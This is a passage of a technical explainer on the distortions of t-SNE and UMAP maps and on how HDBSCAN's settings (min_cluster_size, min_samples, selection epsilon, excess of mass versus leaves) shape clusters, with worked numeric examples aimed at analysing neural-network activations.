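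The gaps between islands are just as hard to interpret. If σ is 1, a point 10 units away has a Gaussian height of about 10⁻²², and a point 20 units away has one of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Both are practically zero, and most software doesn't store them. t-SNE therefore treats two clusters the same whether they are 10 or 20 units apart. Where they end up on the map depends largely on the starting positions and repulsion from other points.

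De Bodt and colleagues therefore recommend removing the numbers from the axes of t-SNE and UMAP maps, so that readers don't use them to measure distances. The individual axes have no meaning either, because rotating the map doesn't change the loss.

A t-SNE map can also show a gap where the data have points. De Bodt and colleagues mapped the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations. They warn that a person whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster on a t-SNE map instead of between two. PCA showed more of the intermediate positions. For example, it placed Central and South American participants, who often have European, African and Indigenous ancestry, between the other groups. Similarly, an article about a football club's finances might land among the sports articles or the business articles, leaving a gap between two topics that overlap.

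### Continuous variation drawn as islands

t-SNE can split smoothly varying data into groups that look like separate categories. De Bodt and colleagues found this in measurements of 20,300 cells from brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory. The cells came from samples up to 120 days old, and they change gradually as the tissue develops. UMAP and especially t-SNE showed separate clusters instead of this gradual change. Laplacian eigenmaps, a spectral method that arranges points by their links to neighbours, recovered the gradual change, and its first coordinate corresponded to the age of the tissue.

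Bad starting positions can also make t-SNE tear or tangle a continuous shape. Linderman and Steinerberger saw t-SNE turn the "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, into knots when it started from random positions. But de Bodt and colleagues started their t-SNE map of the organoids from PCA, so a random start can't explain its clusters.

t-SNE can show gaps in a continuum, probably because the map exaggerates small variations in density. Points on either side of a slightly sparser stretch have most of their neighbours on their own side, so attraction across the stretch is weak and repulsion can widen it into a visible gap. Stronger attraction reduces the problem but loses fine detail.

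This matters for neural networks because a layer may encode some properties on a scale. Suppose a language model represents how positive a review is along a smooth curve, and the sample contains many one-star and five-star reviews but few in between. The map might show two separate groups, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the network sorts reviews into two types. Colouring the points by star rating would show whether the order continues across the gap, and adding more reviews with middling ratings might close it.

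t-SNE can also show trajectories that don't exist in the data. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists these among the known faults of t-SNE and UMAP, along with exaggerated differences between clusters and lost variation in density. A thin bridge of points between two clusters is therefore weak evidence of a gradual transition.

### How many neighbours survive

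De Bodt and colleagues used two measures of how well different kinds of maps preserve the original structure. The first is neighbour preservation, the share of a point's ten nearest neighbours in the original space that are still among its ten nearest on the map. The second is the correlation between distances in the original space and distances on the map, which reflects large-scale structure.

They compared six methods, including multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to reproduce all the distances directly. These are the results for four of the methods on 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia and 23,800 cells from mouse cortex:

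| Method | Wikipedia: neighbours preserved | Wikipedia: distance correlation | Mouse cells: neighbours preserved | Mouse cells: distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-SNE | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| UMAP | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| PCA | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| MDS | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

t-SNE preserved the most neighbours on all four datasets in the review, but the figure for Wikipedia is still low in absolute terms. Of the ten paragraphs closest to a given paragraph on the t-SNE map, on average only two or three are among its true ten nearest. On the UMAP map it is fewer than one. A researcher who wants to know which texts a layer encodes most similarly to a given text should look up its neighbours in the original space.

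The share of 0.26 is still more than 12,000 times better than chance, since the expected share in a random arrangement of 485,900 points is about 0.00002. The measure is also strict, because even the eleventh-nearest paragraph counts as a miss. De Bodt and colleagues therefore also calculated a score that combines neighbourhoods of all sizes, from a single neighbour to almost the whole collection, with more weight on the small ones. t-SNE again came first on Wikipedia, with 0.21, compared with 0.13 for UMAP and 0.07 for MDS.

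No single score can identify the best map. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, for example, MDS had by far the highest distance correlation, but its map was a fuzzy cloud without useful structure. This is because the distances between the paragraphs are all similar, and a flat picture can't reproduce them meaningfully. The t-SNE and UMAP maps had much lower correlations but showed recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics.

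PCA and MDS clearly separated the mouse cells into three major classes: two kinds of neurons and the non-neural cells. t-SNE and UMAP showed about a dozen families of cells, but not how those families group into classes. Someone who sees twelve clusters on a t-SNE map of activations could likewise miss that they form three larger groups, so a PCA plot is worth making as well.

### Whether the maps are still useful

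Biologists have debated whether these distortions make the maps worthless. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data severely. They found such extensive distortions in maps of single cells that they consider the maps counter-productive even for exploration, and they recommend methods aimed at a specific hypothesis instead.

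Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that Chari and Pachter had used inadequate measures of quality. The title refers to Chari and Pachter's comparison of the maps to data forced into the shape of an elephant. Lause and colleagues agree that t-SNE and UMAP don't preserve distances, but they measured how well the maps preserve neighbourhoods and known cell classes, and concluded that the maps can still provide biologically relevant information.

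The two sides disagree more about what a map is for than about the facts. Chari and Pachter are right that distortion is unavoidable. Bergam and colleagues cite a more recent proof that any method that maps data into a fixed, small number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbours in almost all possible datasets. But real datasets are very unlike most possible ones, and the review's results for Wikipedia and mouse cells show that t-SNE can preserve a good deal of local structure. (Kobak is an author of both the reply and the review, so the two aren't independent.) The evidence supports using a map to find groups worth investigating, but not to compare distances between groups.

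In practice, many researchers do exactly that. Cashman and colleagues examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business that contain pictures of reduced data. In 46 of them, the text compared several clusters, and in 34 it gave a meaning to regions or axes of the picture. Most of the papers used PCA, where distances and axes do have some meaning, so these numbers aren't error rates. But Cashman and colleagues found that misinterpretation was common, and they describe several kinds:

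- treating distances between clusters as meaningful on maps that don't preserve them
- labelling the axes "TSNE1" and "TSNE2", adding grid lines, or using the four quarters of a map to define four clusters
- looking for clusters with PCA, which can merge groups that are separate in the original space
- running statistical tests on the reduced data instead of the original data

In one paper on brain activity in mice, researchers used a neural network to reduce images to two dimensions, then compared experimental conditions by the points' average distance from the centre of their group. Such a method can stretch some regions and shrink others, so a difference in spread in the plot may not exist in the data.

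Cashman and colleagues left out computer science, so their survey doesn't show how often people who study neural networks make these mistakes. But they describe a habit that is familiar from papers on activations. Researchers colour the points by a known category and treat separated colours as confirmation that the data contain information about the category. Because the reduction discards information, a category can look mixed on the map even when the full vectors separate it well. Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the original data instead.

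## How HDBSCAN forms clusters and how its settings change them

HDBSCAN finds clusters by a fixed rule instead of relying on a viewer's judgement of a map. The rule uses only the distances between points, so HDBSCAN can run on activations, feature directions or a lower-dimensional version of either.

The documentation of hdbscan, a widely used Python package for the algorithm, compares clusters to islands of high density in a sparse sea. At a low sea level, all the points may sit on one island. As the water rises, points near the shore go under, and the island may split into smaller islands. HDBSCAN follows this process from the lowest level to the highest, then keeps the islands that hold many points over a wide range of levels.

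Seven points on a line are enough to show every step: 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 20.

### Distances that take density into account

HDBSCAN first measures how crowded the surroundings of each point are. A point's core distance is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, so it is small in dense regions and large in sparse ones. This example uses k = 2, the second nearest other point:

| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 20 |
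|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core distance | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

It then replaces the distance between every two points a and b with their mutual reachability distance:

max(core(a), core(b), d(a, b))

Points 0 and 1 are 1 apart, but point 0 has a core distance of 2, so their mutual reachability distance is 2. The distance between points 12 and 20 rises from 8 to 9. Points 2 and 10 stay 8 apart because neither has a core distance above 8.

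This change pushes isolated points away from everything else. The next step, single linkage, joins two groups through their closest pair of points. With ordinary distances, one stray point halfway between two groups can act as a bridge and join them too early. A larger k weakens the bridge by giving the stray point a larger core distance.

Next, HDBSCAN builds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points with the smallest total length. In the example, the links between consecutive points have lengths 2, 2, 8, 2, 2 and 9. Point 20 is also 9 away from point 11, so a tree that attaches it there would be equally short. Dell'Amico (2019) notes in *FISHDBC* that such ties are common, because one point's large core distance can set the length of several links.

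If we cut every link in the tree longer than some threshold, the remaining pieces are the same groups we would get by linking every pair of points within that threshold. The tree therefore holds everything HDBSCAN needs, with only 9,999 links for 10,000 points. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (McInnes and Healy, 2017) shows how to build the tree without computing every distance, although this saves less computation as the number of dimensions grows.

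### Which splits count

Lowering the threshold cuts the links, longest first. Below a distance of 9, point 20 separates from the rest. Below 8, the other six points split into {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12}. Below 2, both groups split into single points. HDBSCAN records these splits by density level, λ = 1/distance, at λ = 1/9, 1/8 and 1/2.

In a large collection, most cuts detach only a point or two from a big group, and it would be odd to treat each of these as the birth of a new cluster. The setting min_cluster_size decides which cuts count:

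- If both pieces have at least min_cluster_size points, the old cluster ends and two new ones begin.
- If only one piece is large enough, it continues as the same cluster, and the points in the smaller piece drop out of it.
- If neither piece is large enough, the cluster ends.

The result is a much smaller tree, called the condensed tree. With a min_cluster_size of 3, point 20 drops out of the full set at λ = 1/9, and the set splits into two clusters at λ = 1/8. Both clusters end at λ = 1/2.

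### Stability and selection

The condensed tree usually contains clusters within clusters, and HDBSCAN has to choose a set that doesn't overlap. It gives each cluster a stability score, which adds up how long each of its points stayed:

S = Σ (1/ε_leave − 1/ε_birth)

Here ε_birth is the distance at which the cluster appeared. ε_leave is the distance at which the point left it, either by dropping out or because the cluster ended. Both clusters in the example have a stability of 3 × (1/2 − 1/8) = 1.125.

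The standard selection method, called excess of mass, starts with the smallest clusters and works upwards. At each split, it compares the parent's stability with the combined stability of the best selection below it, and keeps whichever is larger. For example, a cluster of 100 points that appears at a distance of 10 and splits into two halves at a distance of 5 has a stability of 100 × (1/5 − 1/10) = 10. If all the points stay in the two halves until a distance of 4, their combined stability is 100 × (1/4 − 1/5) = 5, so HDBSCAN keeps the parent. If they stay until a distance of 2.5, the combined stability is 20, so HDBSCAN keeps the halves.

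In the seven-point example, the only cluster above the two groups is the full set. By default, HDBSCAN never returns the full set as a cluster. Even if allowed, it would not be selected here, because its stability is 6 × 1/8 + 1/9 = 0.86, compared with 2.25 for the two groups together. HDBSCAN therefore returns the two groups as clusters and labels point 20 as noise (−1).

Raising min_cluster_size from 3 to 4 makes both three-point pieces from the cut at a distance of 8 too small, so no split qualifies. Only the full set is left, which HDBSCAN rejects by default, and all seven points become noise. With allow_single_cluster switched on, HDBSCAN would return one cluster instead. When HDBSCAN labels everything as noise, the points may therefore still form one large cloud, or real groups that are smaller than the minimum.

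### DBSCAN and k-means on the same points

DBSCAN, the 1996 algorithm that HDBSCAN extends, uses a single distance threshold, ε, which the user chooses. The clusters are the groups that remain after cutting every link longer than ε. The original version also adds border points to clusters, which have too few neighbours of their own but lie within ε of a point that has enough. For the seven points, any ε of at least 2 and less than 8 gives the same two clusters as HDBSCAN.

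A single level fails when clusters differ in density. For example, a third group at 100, 120 and 140 would have the same shape as the other two but be 20 times as spread out. DBSCAN can join its three points only if ε is at least 40, but the two tight groups merge as soon as ε reaches 8, so no value of ε finds all three groups. HDBSCAN finds them by splitting the ten points at a distance of 80 into the loose group and the other seven points, then splitting those seven at 8.

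The loose group's stability is 3 × (1/40 − 1/80) = 0.0375, a thirtieth of each tight group's. HDBSCAN still keeps this group because it compares a cluster only with the clusters that contain it or that it contains. Stability favours dense clusters, so it is a poor way to rank the final ones.

K-means has to assign every point to a cluster, so when the user asks for two clusters among the original seven points, it puts 20 with 10, 11 and 12. This moves that cluster's centre from 11 to 13.25. If the user asks for three, k-means gives 20 its own cluster. McInnes and Healy call this partitioning rather than clustering. They argue that a method for exploring unfamiliar data should give some indication when the data contain no clear clusters, which k-means does not do.

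Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN has no random starting point. If its clusters change when a researcher repeats an analysis on the same vectors, the cause is usually an earlier step, such as UMAP.

### Minimum cluster size

Four settings do most of the work:

| Setting | Default | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| min_cluster_size | 5 | Higher values give fewer, larger clusters |
| min_samples | Same as min_cluster_size | Higher values give more noise and confine clusters to denser regions |
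| cluster_selection_epsilon | 0 | Higher values rejoin clusters that separated at short distances |
| cluster_selection_method | Excess of mass ("eom") | "leaf" gives more, smaller clusters |

Ideally, the research question determines min_cluster_size. A researcher who hopes to find a group of 12 feature directions for the months can't use a value of 15. But a low value can break large groups into fragments. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) tested HDBSCAN on image vectors from 30 species, with a min_cluster_size of 15 and min_samples of 5. When each species had a similar number of images, the clusters matched the species closely, scoring 0.943 out of 1. When the numbers were extremely uneven, the same settings produced 300 to 400 clusters. This is probably because a species with thousands of images has many dense spots of 15 or more images.

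The paper recommends a min_cluster_size of 150 and min_samples of 50 for large collections. These settings would prevent any species with fewer than 150 images from forming its own cluster, so they only suit people who know roughly how small their smallest group is. DBSCAN did worse in the same tests. With settings tuned for very uneven data, it labelled 72% to 78% of the images as outliers when the data were even.

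Sometimes several values of min_cluster_size are right, because the data have groups within groups. *Multi-Resolution Clustering with PLSCAN*, a tutorial for fast_hdbscan (a faster version of the package), uses 1,200 artificial points in three large groups that together contain eight smaller ones. A high min_cluster_size can find the three large groups, and a lower one can find the eight smaller ones. In a language model's activations, a "football" group could sit inside a "sport" group in the same way.

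It therefore makes sense to run HDBSCAN over a range of values and see which conclusions hold throughout. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) does this for vectors computed from language-model outputs on 12 topics. The sweep covered every combination of min_cluster_size from 3 to 100 and min_samples from 1 to 10 for each topic, a total of 11,760 runs. The median number of clusters per topic never fell below 3.5, and it was at least 8 whenever min_cluster_size was 15 or less. The exact number of clusters depends on the settings, but a typical topic had more than two across the whole range tested.

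Varying min_cluster_size can also help to tell clusters from a continuum. *Clustering without clusters* (2026), a study of brain recordings, varied it from 0.25% to 12% of the number of points and recorded the number of clusters and the share of noise. If there are several real clusters, their number should hold steady over part of the range, whereas a continuum should look like a single core that shrinks as the minimum size changes. The study repeated the sweep on independent samples, which guards against reading too much into one curve.

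### min_samples and the two ways of counting

min_samples sets k, the number of neighbours in the core distance. A larger value averages out small bumps in density, so fewer peaks survive, and it usually pushes more points into noise.

Two common programs count the neighbours differently. scikit-learn's *HDBSCAN* includes the point itself, so k = 2 in the example corresponds to a min_samples of 3. The hdbscan package's *API Reference* gives the same definition, but the package's code doesn't follow it. The code, in McInnes, Astels and Healy's *Source code for hdbscan.hdbscan_*, looks up min_samples + 1 neighbours, the first of which is the point itself, so k = 2 corresponds to a min_samples of 2.

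That difference of one can determine whether the algorithm finds any clusters. Suppose a user sets min_cluster_size to 3 for the seven points and leaves min_samples at its default, which is also 3. scikit-learn then uses k = 2 and finds the two clusters. hdbscan uses k = 3. Each group has only three members, so every member's third nearest neighbour lies outside its group, and the core distances rise to between 8 and 10. No cut leaves at least three points on each side, so hdbscan labels all seven points as noise. More generally, a group needs more than k members for each member's k-th nearest neighbour to lie within the group.

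No value of min_samples suits all data. Araujo Neto, Sander and colleagues ran HDBSCAN on two artificial datasets with every value from 2 to 100 (*Efficient Computation of Multiple Density-Based Clustering Hierarchies*, 2017). HDBSCAN labelled every point in the first dataset as noise at values above 24, but only above 24 did it begin to separate two structures in the second. They write that a small change in the setting usually had little or no effect, but that someone with a new dataset can't know in advance whether to try 5 or 50. Different parts of one dataset may also need different values.

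Part of this contrast may be due to min_cluster_size. Many users tie the two settings together, and Bot, McInnes and Aerts (2025) note in *Persistent Multiscale Density-based Clustering* that Araujo Neto and colleagues' method varies both at once. If the clusters in the first dataset had 24 points each, raising min_cluster_size above 24 would have been enough to remove them.

Araujo Neto and colleagues' main contribution was a faster way to run HDBSCAN over a range of min_samples values. Changing min_samples changes the mutual reachability distances, so HDBSCAN normally has to build a new minimum spanning tree from all pairs of points. But if a third point c is closer to both a and b than they are to each other, the tree can connect a and b through c with shorter links, so the direct link between them can be discarded. They proved that the links left after this elimination for the largest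 min_samples include all those needed for smaller values. They compute this reduced set once and build every tree from it, which gave them over 100 hierarchies in about the time of two ordinary runs.

Because HDBSCAN applies min_cluster_size only after building the tree, varying it takes even less computation. There is little reason to report only one combination of settings when a computer can run hundreds.

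### A distance threshold for small clusters

With a low min_cluster_size, HDBSCAN can split dense regions into many small clusters. Malzer and Baum (2019), in *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection*, found this when clustering about 2,800 GPS positions where a ride-sharing service had picked up or dropped off passengers. They wanted to keep groups as small as four or five, because a quiet street may have only that many stops. But a minimum of 4 also produced a huge number of tiny clusters around the train station. A higher minimum solved that problem but lost the small groups on quiet streets. DBSCAN with an ε of 5 metres clustered the station well but missed groups whose points were farther apart.

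Their solution, the setting cluster_selection_epsilon, leaves the tree as it is and changes only which clusters HDBSCAN selects. HDBSCAN starts from each of the smallest clusters and moves up the tree until it reaches one that separated from its parent at a distance greater than cluster_selection_epsilon. It selects that cluster and ignores any further splits inside it.

In the ten-point example, a threshold of 20 merges the two tight groups, which separated at a distance of 8, into one cluster of the seven points from 0 to 20. This cluster and the loose group separated from each other at 80, above the threshold, so both stay. DBSCAN with an ε of 20 would also produce the cluster of seven, but it would discard the loose group.

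On the GPS data, a threshold of 5 metres gave Malzer and Baum the results they wanted in both kinds of area. They also tested the method on an artificial dataset and on radar reflections from pedestrians and vehicles, scoring the results with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance. The threshold raised the score from 0.28 to 1 on the artificial data and from 0.80 to 1 on the radar data. However, they used the true labels to help pick the threshold, so a user without labels should not expect to match these scores. More encouragingly, thresholds from 0.1 to 0.38 all gave the best result on the artificial data, whereas DBSCAN's ε had to be between 0.34 and 0.38.

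Distances between activations have no natural unit like the metre, so the threshold is harder to choose than it is for locations on a street. Malzer and Baum acknowledge that the choice becomes difficult in more dimensions. *Clustering without clusters* sets the threshold at 0.35 times the median distance between points, which at least adapts to the scale of the data. The paper uses the threshold to stop HDBSCAN from cutting long, thin shapes into tiny clusters. Any fixed threshold can also hide real subgroups, for the same reason that DBSCAN's ε can.

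### Excess of mass or leaves

The "leaf" method selects every cluster that does not split further, without comparing stabilities. This gives the finest grouping that min_cluster_size allows. It also tends to label more points as noise, since points that dropped out of a parent before it split belong to none of the leaves.

hdbscan's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends leaves when the standard method returns one huge cluster and a few small ones far away. In that situation the huge cluster may have internal structure that is faint compared with the gap around the small ones. For example, if a sample of activations comes mostly from English prose with a little computer code, excess of mass might return only "prose" and "code", while leaves could separate topics within the prose.

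For other purposes, fine subdivision is unhelpful. *IMF-aware N-body forward modelling of membership selection functions for young open clusters* (2026), a study of groups of stars born together, uses excess of mass because the goal is to recover each group whole.

Leaves depend heavily on min_cluster_size. Bot and colleagues compared excess of mass with leaves on 17 datasets with known classes, setting min_cluster_size and k to 4. The average adjusted Rand index was 0.58 for excess of mass and 0.16 for leaves. On 70,000 images of handwritten digits, leaves scored 0.01. A minimum of four images allows thousands of clusters in a dataset that large, so the low score is mostly a reason not to combine leaves with a tiny minimum.

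### What noise and membership strength mean

A noise point is any point outside the selected clusters. The label describes density at the chosen settings, not the quality of the data. *Clustering without clusters* notes that a segment of its brain recordings labelled as noise need not contain electrical interference. Likewise, a noise label does not mean that the network has encoded a token badly, and the same caution applies to sparse autoencoder features that HDBSCAN leaves unassigned.

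HDBSCAN can label a point as noise even when it lies in a denser region than points that form a cluster. In the ten-point example without a distance threshold, point 20 is noise with a core distance of 9, while the members of the loose group have core distances of 20 to 40 and still form a cluster. Point 20 is noise because no other points are grouped with it at any level where it is separate from the tight groups.

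HDBSCAN also returns a membership strength between 0 and 1 for each point. For a point in a cluster, this is the density level λ at which the point left the cluster, divided by the highest λ the cluster reached. Points in the dense core have a strength near 1, points on the edge have lower values, and noise points have 0.

The hdbscan package stores these strengths under the name "probabilities", which can mislead because they compare a point with the rest of its own cluster and don't measure whether the cluster is real. All six clustered points in the seven-point example have a strength of 1, and three points that were close together by chance could also have a strength of 1. The value also depends on the settings. In the ten-point example, point 20 has a strength of 0 without a threshold. A threshold of 20 merges the tight groups, and point 20 becomes a member with a strength of (1/9) /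 (1/8) = 0.89.

Noise points also complicate the scoring of clusters, because the adjusted Rand index, as Malzer and Baum use it, ignores them. On their artificial dataset, DBSCAN scored a perfect 1 even though it labelled one entire cluster as noise. A method can raise such a score by labelling difficult points as noise, so any score should be reported with the share of noise points.

### Density-based validity scores

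The silhouette score suits round clusters, because it uses average distances. For a long, curved cluster, points at opposite ends may be farther from each other than from a neighbouring cluster, and the score falls even if the clusters are cleanly separated. Density-based cluster validity (DBCV), which Davoud Moulavi and colleagues introduced in 2014, looks at gaps instead. Let w be the widest gap inside a cluster, meaning the longest link in its own spanning tree, and let g be the narrowest gap between it and any other cluster. The cluster's score is

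V = (g − w) / max(g, w)

The overall score is the average of V over the clusters, with each cluster weighted by its share of all the points, including noise. It runs from −1 to 1.

The hdbscan package offers a fast approximation that takes both gaps from the spanning tree it has already built. In the seven-point example, w is 2 and g is 8 for both clusters, so V is 0.75. The clusters hold six of the seven points, so the overall score is 6/7 × 0.75 = 0.64.

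Araujo Neto and colleagues suggest using DBCV to pick promising results from many hierarchies. This is reasonable for narrowing down a long list, but tuning the settings to maximise the score has several problems.

DBCV can give a clustering a higher score for labelling more points as noise. Suppose one setting puts every point into clusters with an average V of 0.5, for a total of 0.5. Another labels 40% of the points as noise, including all those between the clusters, and reaches an average V of 0.9 on the rest. Its total is higher, at 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the points between the clusters were evidence of a gradual transition, the second setting would score higher because it excluded that evidence.

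Another weakness of the fast version is that its distances depend on min_samples. If we keep the same two clusters in the example but measure core distances to the nearest neighbour instead of the second nearest, w falls to 1 and the overall score rises from 0.64 to 0.75. The hdbscan reference page says that the score may not be an objective measure of quality and should be used only to compare settings, but even those comparisons are doubtful when min_samples varies.

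Picking the best of many scores is as misleading as picking the best of many maps, and a sweep like the one for the 12 topics tries 980 combinations per topic. DBCV also defines clusters in much the same way as HDBSCAN, so a high score partly confirms that HDBSCAN did what it was designed to do. To judge a tuned score, a researcher would need to compare it with the best score from the same search on comparable data without clusters.

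### Choosing settings in practice

Some researchers avoid tuning by fixing the settings in advance. The study of young star clusters uses a min_cluster_size of 10 and min_samples of 5 throughout, partly to limit repeated tuning. Earlier work on such clusters also used both values. Settings fixed this way may not be the best ones, but researchers can't adjust them to get the result they hope for.

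Astronomers can also calibrate HDBSCAN on simulations. *Nearby stellar substructures in the Galactic halo from DESI Milky Way Survey* (2025) generated 500 artificial star populations with known groups and used them to narrow down the settings before analysing real stars. Someone working with activations could similarly plant groups of known size and tightness among real vectors and check which settings recover them. Settings chosen this way are reliable only to the extent that the planted groups resemble the real ones.

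A riskier approach is to choose whatever settings give a plausible result. *Negative Ties Highlight Hidden Extremes in Social Media Polarization* (2025) reports a sweep over min_samples and cluster_selection_epsilon for sorting posts into topics. The researchers chose values of 1 and 0.000003 because they wanted few outliers and a "reasonable" number of topics. This is sensible for building a usable set of topics, and they show how the results varied. But because the settings were chosen to produce them, the small share of outliers and the number of topics can't be treated as findings about the posts.

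### Successors to HDBSCAN

Bot and colleagues try to remove the need to choose min_cluster_size. Their algorithm, PLSCAN, tracks how the leaf clusters change as min_cluster_size rises from a small starting value. It scores each cluster by the width of the range of minimum sizes over which the cluster remains a leaf. For example, if a cluster of 200 points contains two subgroups of 40 and 60, the subgroups are the leaves for minimum sizes up to 40. Above 40, the smaller subgroup no longer counts as a cluster, so the 200-point cluster becomes a leaf. If it remains a leaf up to a minimum size of 200, its score is 200 − 40 = 160. PLSCAN adds up the scores of all the leaves at each minimum size and selects the size with the highest total. It also returns the clusterings at other peaks in the total score.

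On the tutorial's 1,200 artificial points, the clusterings with three and eight clusters had total scores of 1,200 and 1,050. PLSCAN also returned finer clusterings, including one with 40 clusters, but none of those scored above 388 with the default settings. The two high-scoring clusterings therefore matched the two levels of structure built into the data, although this is an easy case, with compact groups in two dimensions.

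The test on 17 datasets is harder. Bot and colleagues first used UMAP to reduce every dataset to at most 50 dimensions, then compared PLSCAN with HDBSCAN at k = 4:

| Dataset | HDBSCAN, excess of mass | HDBSCAN, leaves | PLSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Photographs in 10 classes, as neural-network vectors | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Newsgroup posts, as neural-network vectors | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
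| E. coli proteins | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

The numbers are adjusted Rand indices, calculated without noise points. PLSCAN beat excess of mass on 13 of the 17 datasets, tied on one and lost on three. The comparison puts HDBSCAN at a disadvantage because its min_cluster_size was also 4, a value few people would choose for 70,000 images. Untuned PLSCAN did better than HDBSCAN with a small default, but a well-tuned HDBSCAN might close much of the gap. Bot and colleagues also varied k between 2 and 50, and HDBSCAN's scores dipped mainly at low values of k.

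PLSCAN applies one minimum cluster size to the whole dataset, so it can struggle when real clusters differ greatly in size. Bot and colleagues say this is a weakness on data like the E. coli proteins. They suggest a starting value of 4 for k, which the user still has to set. They also caution that density peaks may not be the groups a researcher is looking for.

FLASC, another extension of HDBSCAN, looks for branches within a cluster, which HDBSCAN would report as a single group if dense points connect them. Dell'Amico's FISHDBC can add new points without starting again. It computes only some of the distances between points, so its result approximates HDBSCAN's. On eight datasets, the quality of its results was often comparable to HDBSCAN's and sometimes better. Dell'Amico attributes this partly to how FISHDBC breaks ties between equally short spanning trees.

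## Clustering in the original space or after reduction

A researcher can run HDBSCAN on the activations themselves, on a PCA reduction, on a UMAP reduction to between 5 and 20 dimensions, or on the two-dimensional map. Each choice has a different cost:

| Where HDBSCAN runs | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | No reduction step can distort the distances | Slow, and differences in density are faint |
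| PCA, often 10 to 100 dimensions | Faster, and PCA never pushes points apart | PCA may delete the directions that separate groups |
| UMAP, 5 to 20 dimensions | Compact groups that are easy to separate | UMAP changes densities and may split or join groups |
| Two-dimensional map | The clusters match the picture | The same distortions, made worse by lack of room |

### Why density is hard to measure in many dimensions

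HDBSCAN estimates density from core distances. If points fill a d-dimensional space evenly, the number of points within a distance r grows as rᵈ, so halving the density multiplies core distances by 2^(1/d). This is an increase of 41% in 2 dimensions, 3.5% in 20 and 0.09% in 768. In many dimensions, even a region twice as dense as its surroundings therefore hardly stands out.

Neighbourhoods also stop being local in high dimensions. If points fill a ball evenly, the 1% closest to the centre extend a tenth of the way to the edge in two dimensions, 79% of the way in 20 dimensions, and 99.4% in 768. A core distance then reflects the average density of much of the cloud, which blurs any peaks. Collecting more data helps very slowly, because halving the core distances in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as many points.

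Activations probably behave more like the 20-dimensional case, given their estimated intrinsic dimension. But computing time depends on the vectors' full number of dimensions. The *German Text Embedding Clustering Benchmark* (2024) compares clustering algorithms on vectors that language models computed from German texts. It gives no HDBSCAN results for unreduced vectors because the algorithm ran so poorly on them.

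### The seven points with a constant added

We can see what nearly equal distances do to HDBSCAN by adding 1,000 to every squared distance between the seven points from the previous section (0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 20). Independent noise in many extra dimensions has roughly this effect. As before, k is 2.

| | Original | After adding 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Links inside the two groups | 2 | 31.69 |
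| Link between the two groups | 8 | 32.62 |
| Link to point 20 | 9 | 32.88 |
| Stability of each group | 1.125 | 0.0027 |
| Stability of the full set | 0.86 | 0.214 |

The links keep their order, so HDBSCAN builds the same tree. But each group now lasts only from a distance of 32.62 to 31.69, and its stability falls to 3 × (1/31.69 − 1/32.62), or about 0.0027.

With default settings HDBSCAN still returns the two groups, because it never returns the full set as a cluster. With allow_single_cluster on, it now returns the full set, which has a stability of 0.214 compared with 0.0054 for the two groups. Originally the two groups had the higher stability, at 2.25 compared with 0.86.

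In a larger tree, the default result can change as well. In the earlier example, a cluster of 100 points appears at a distance of 10 and splits at 5 into two halves that last until 2.5. HDBSCAN keeps the halves because their combined stability is 20, while the parent's is 10. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances lowers the halves' combined stability to 0.029 and the parent's to 0.108, so HDBSCAN keeps the parent instead.

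This happens because when the constant is large, a cluster's stability depends almost entirely on differences between squared distances. The parent's range counts for 10² − 5² = 75 per point, and the halves' range only 5² − 2.5² = 18.75. Noise in many dimensions can therefore push HDBSCAN's standard selection method towards fewer and larger clusters. The leaf method doesn't use stability, so it returns the same clusters with or without the constant. Real noise is never exactly constant, though, and would also change the order of some links.

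t-SNE ignores the added constant, as Bergam and colleagues proved, so running HDBSCAN on the map would give the same clusters with the same stability both times. In the original space, the tree at least shows how slight the separation has become, since the distance at which the groups join is only 3% larger than the distances inside them.

### PCA can merge groups but can't tear them

PCA without rescaling can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it, so core distances and mutual reachability distances cannot grow either. A group of points that is connected at some distance threshold in the original space therefore stays connected at that threshold after PCA.

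PCA's errors are easier to reason about because projecting onto fewer components never increases the distance between points. If two clusters are 5 units apart after PCA, they are at least 5 units apart in the original space. However, the points within each cluster may be much more spread out in the original space, so the gap may be smaller relative to that spread than it looks after PCA. PCA can also merge groups that differ only along the discarded directions, which is a more serious error.

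PCA often helps clustering less than UMAP. In the *German Text Embedding Clustering Benchmark*, UMAP raised the scores of k-means and another standard algorithm by about 13% to 15% on average, while PCA gave by far the worst results. Reducing the data to 50 dimensions may also leave too many dimensions for differences in density to be clear.

### What UMAP does to density

UMAP produces much clearer density peaks, but they are partly artefacts of the method. In the seven-point example, point 20's nearest neighbour is point 12, at a distance of 8. UMAP gives that link a weight of 1, the same as the link between 11 and 12, which are only 1 apart. It therefore pulls point 20 towards the group as strongly as it pulls the group's members together. HDBSCAN labels point 20 as noise in the original space but might well assign it to a cluster after UMAP.

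UMAP and t-SNE both tend to draw a loose group about as compactly as a tight one. After either reduction, HDBSCAN measures density in the new layout, so its noise labels and membership strengths no longer reflect the density of the original activations.

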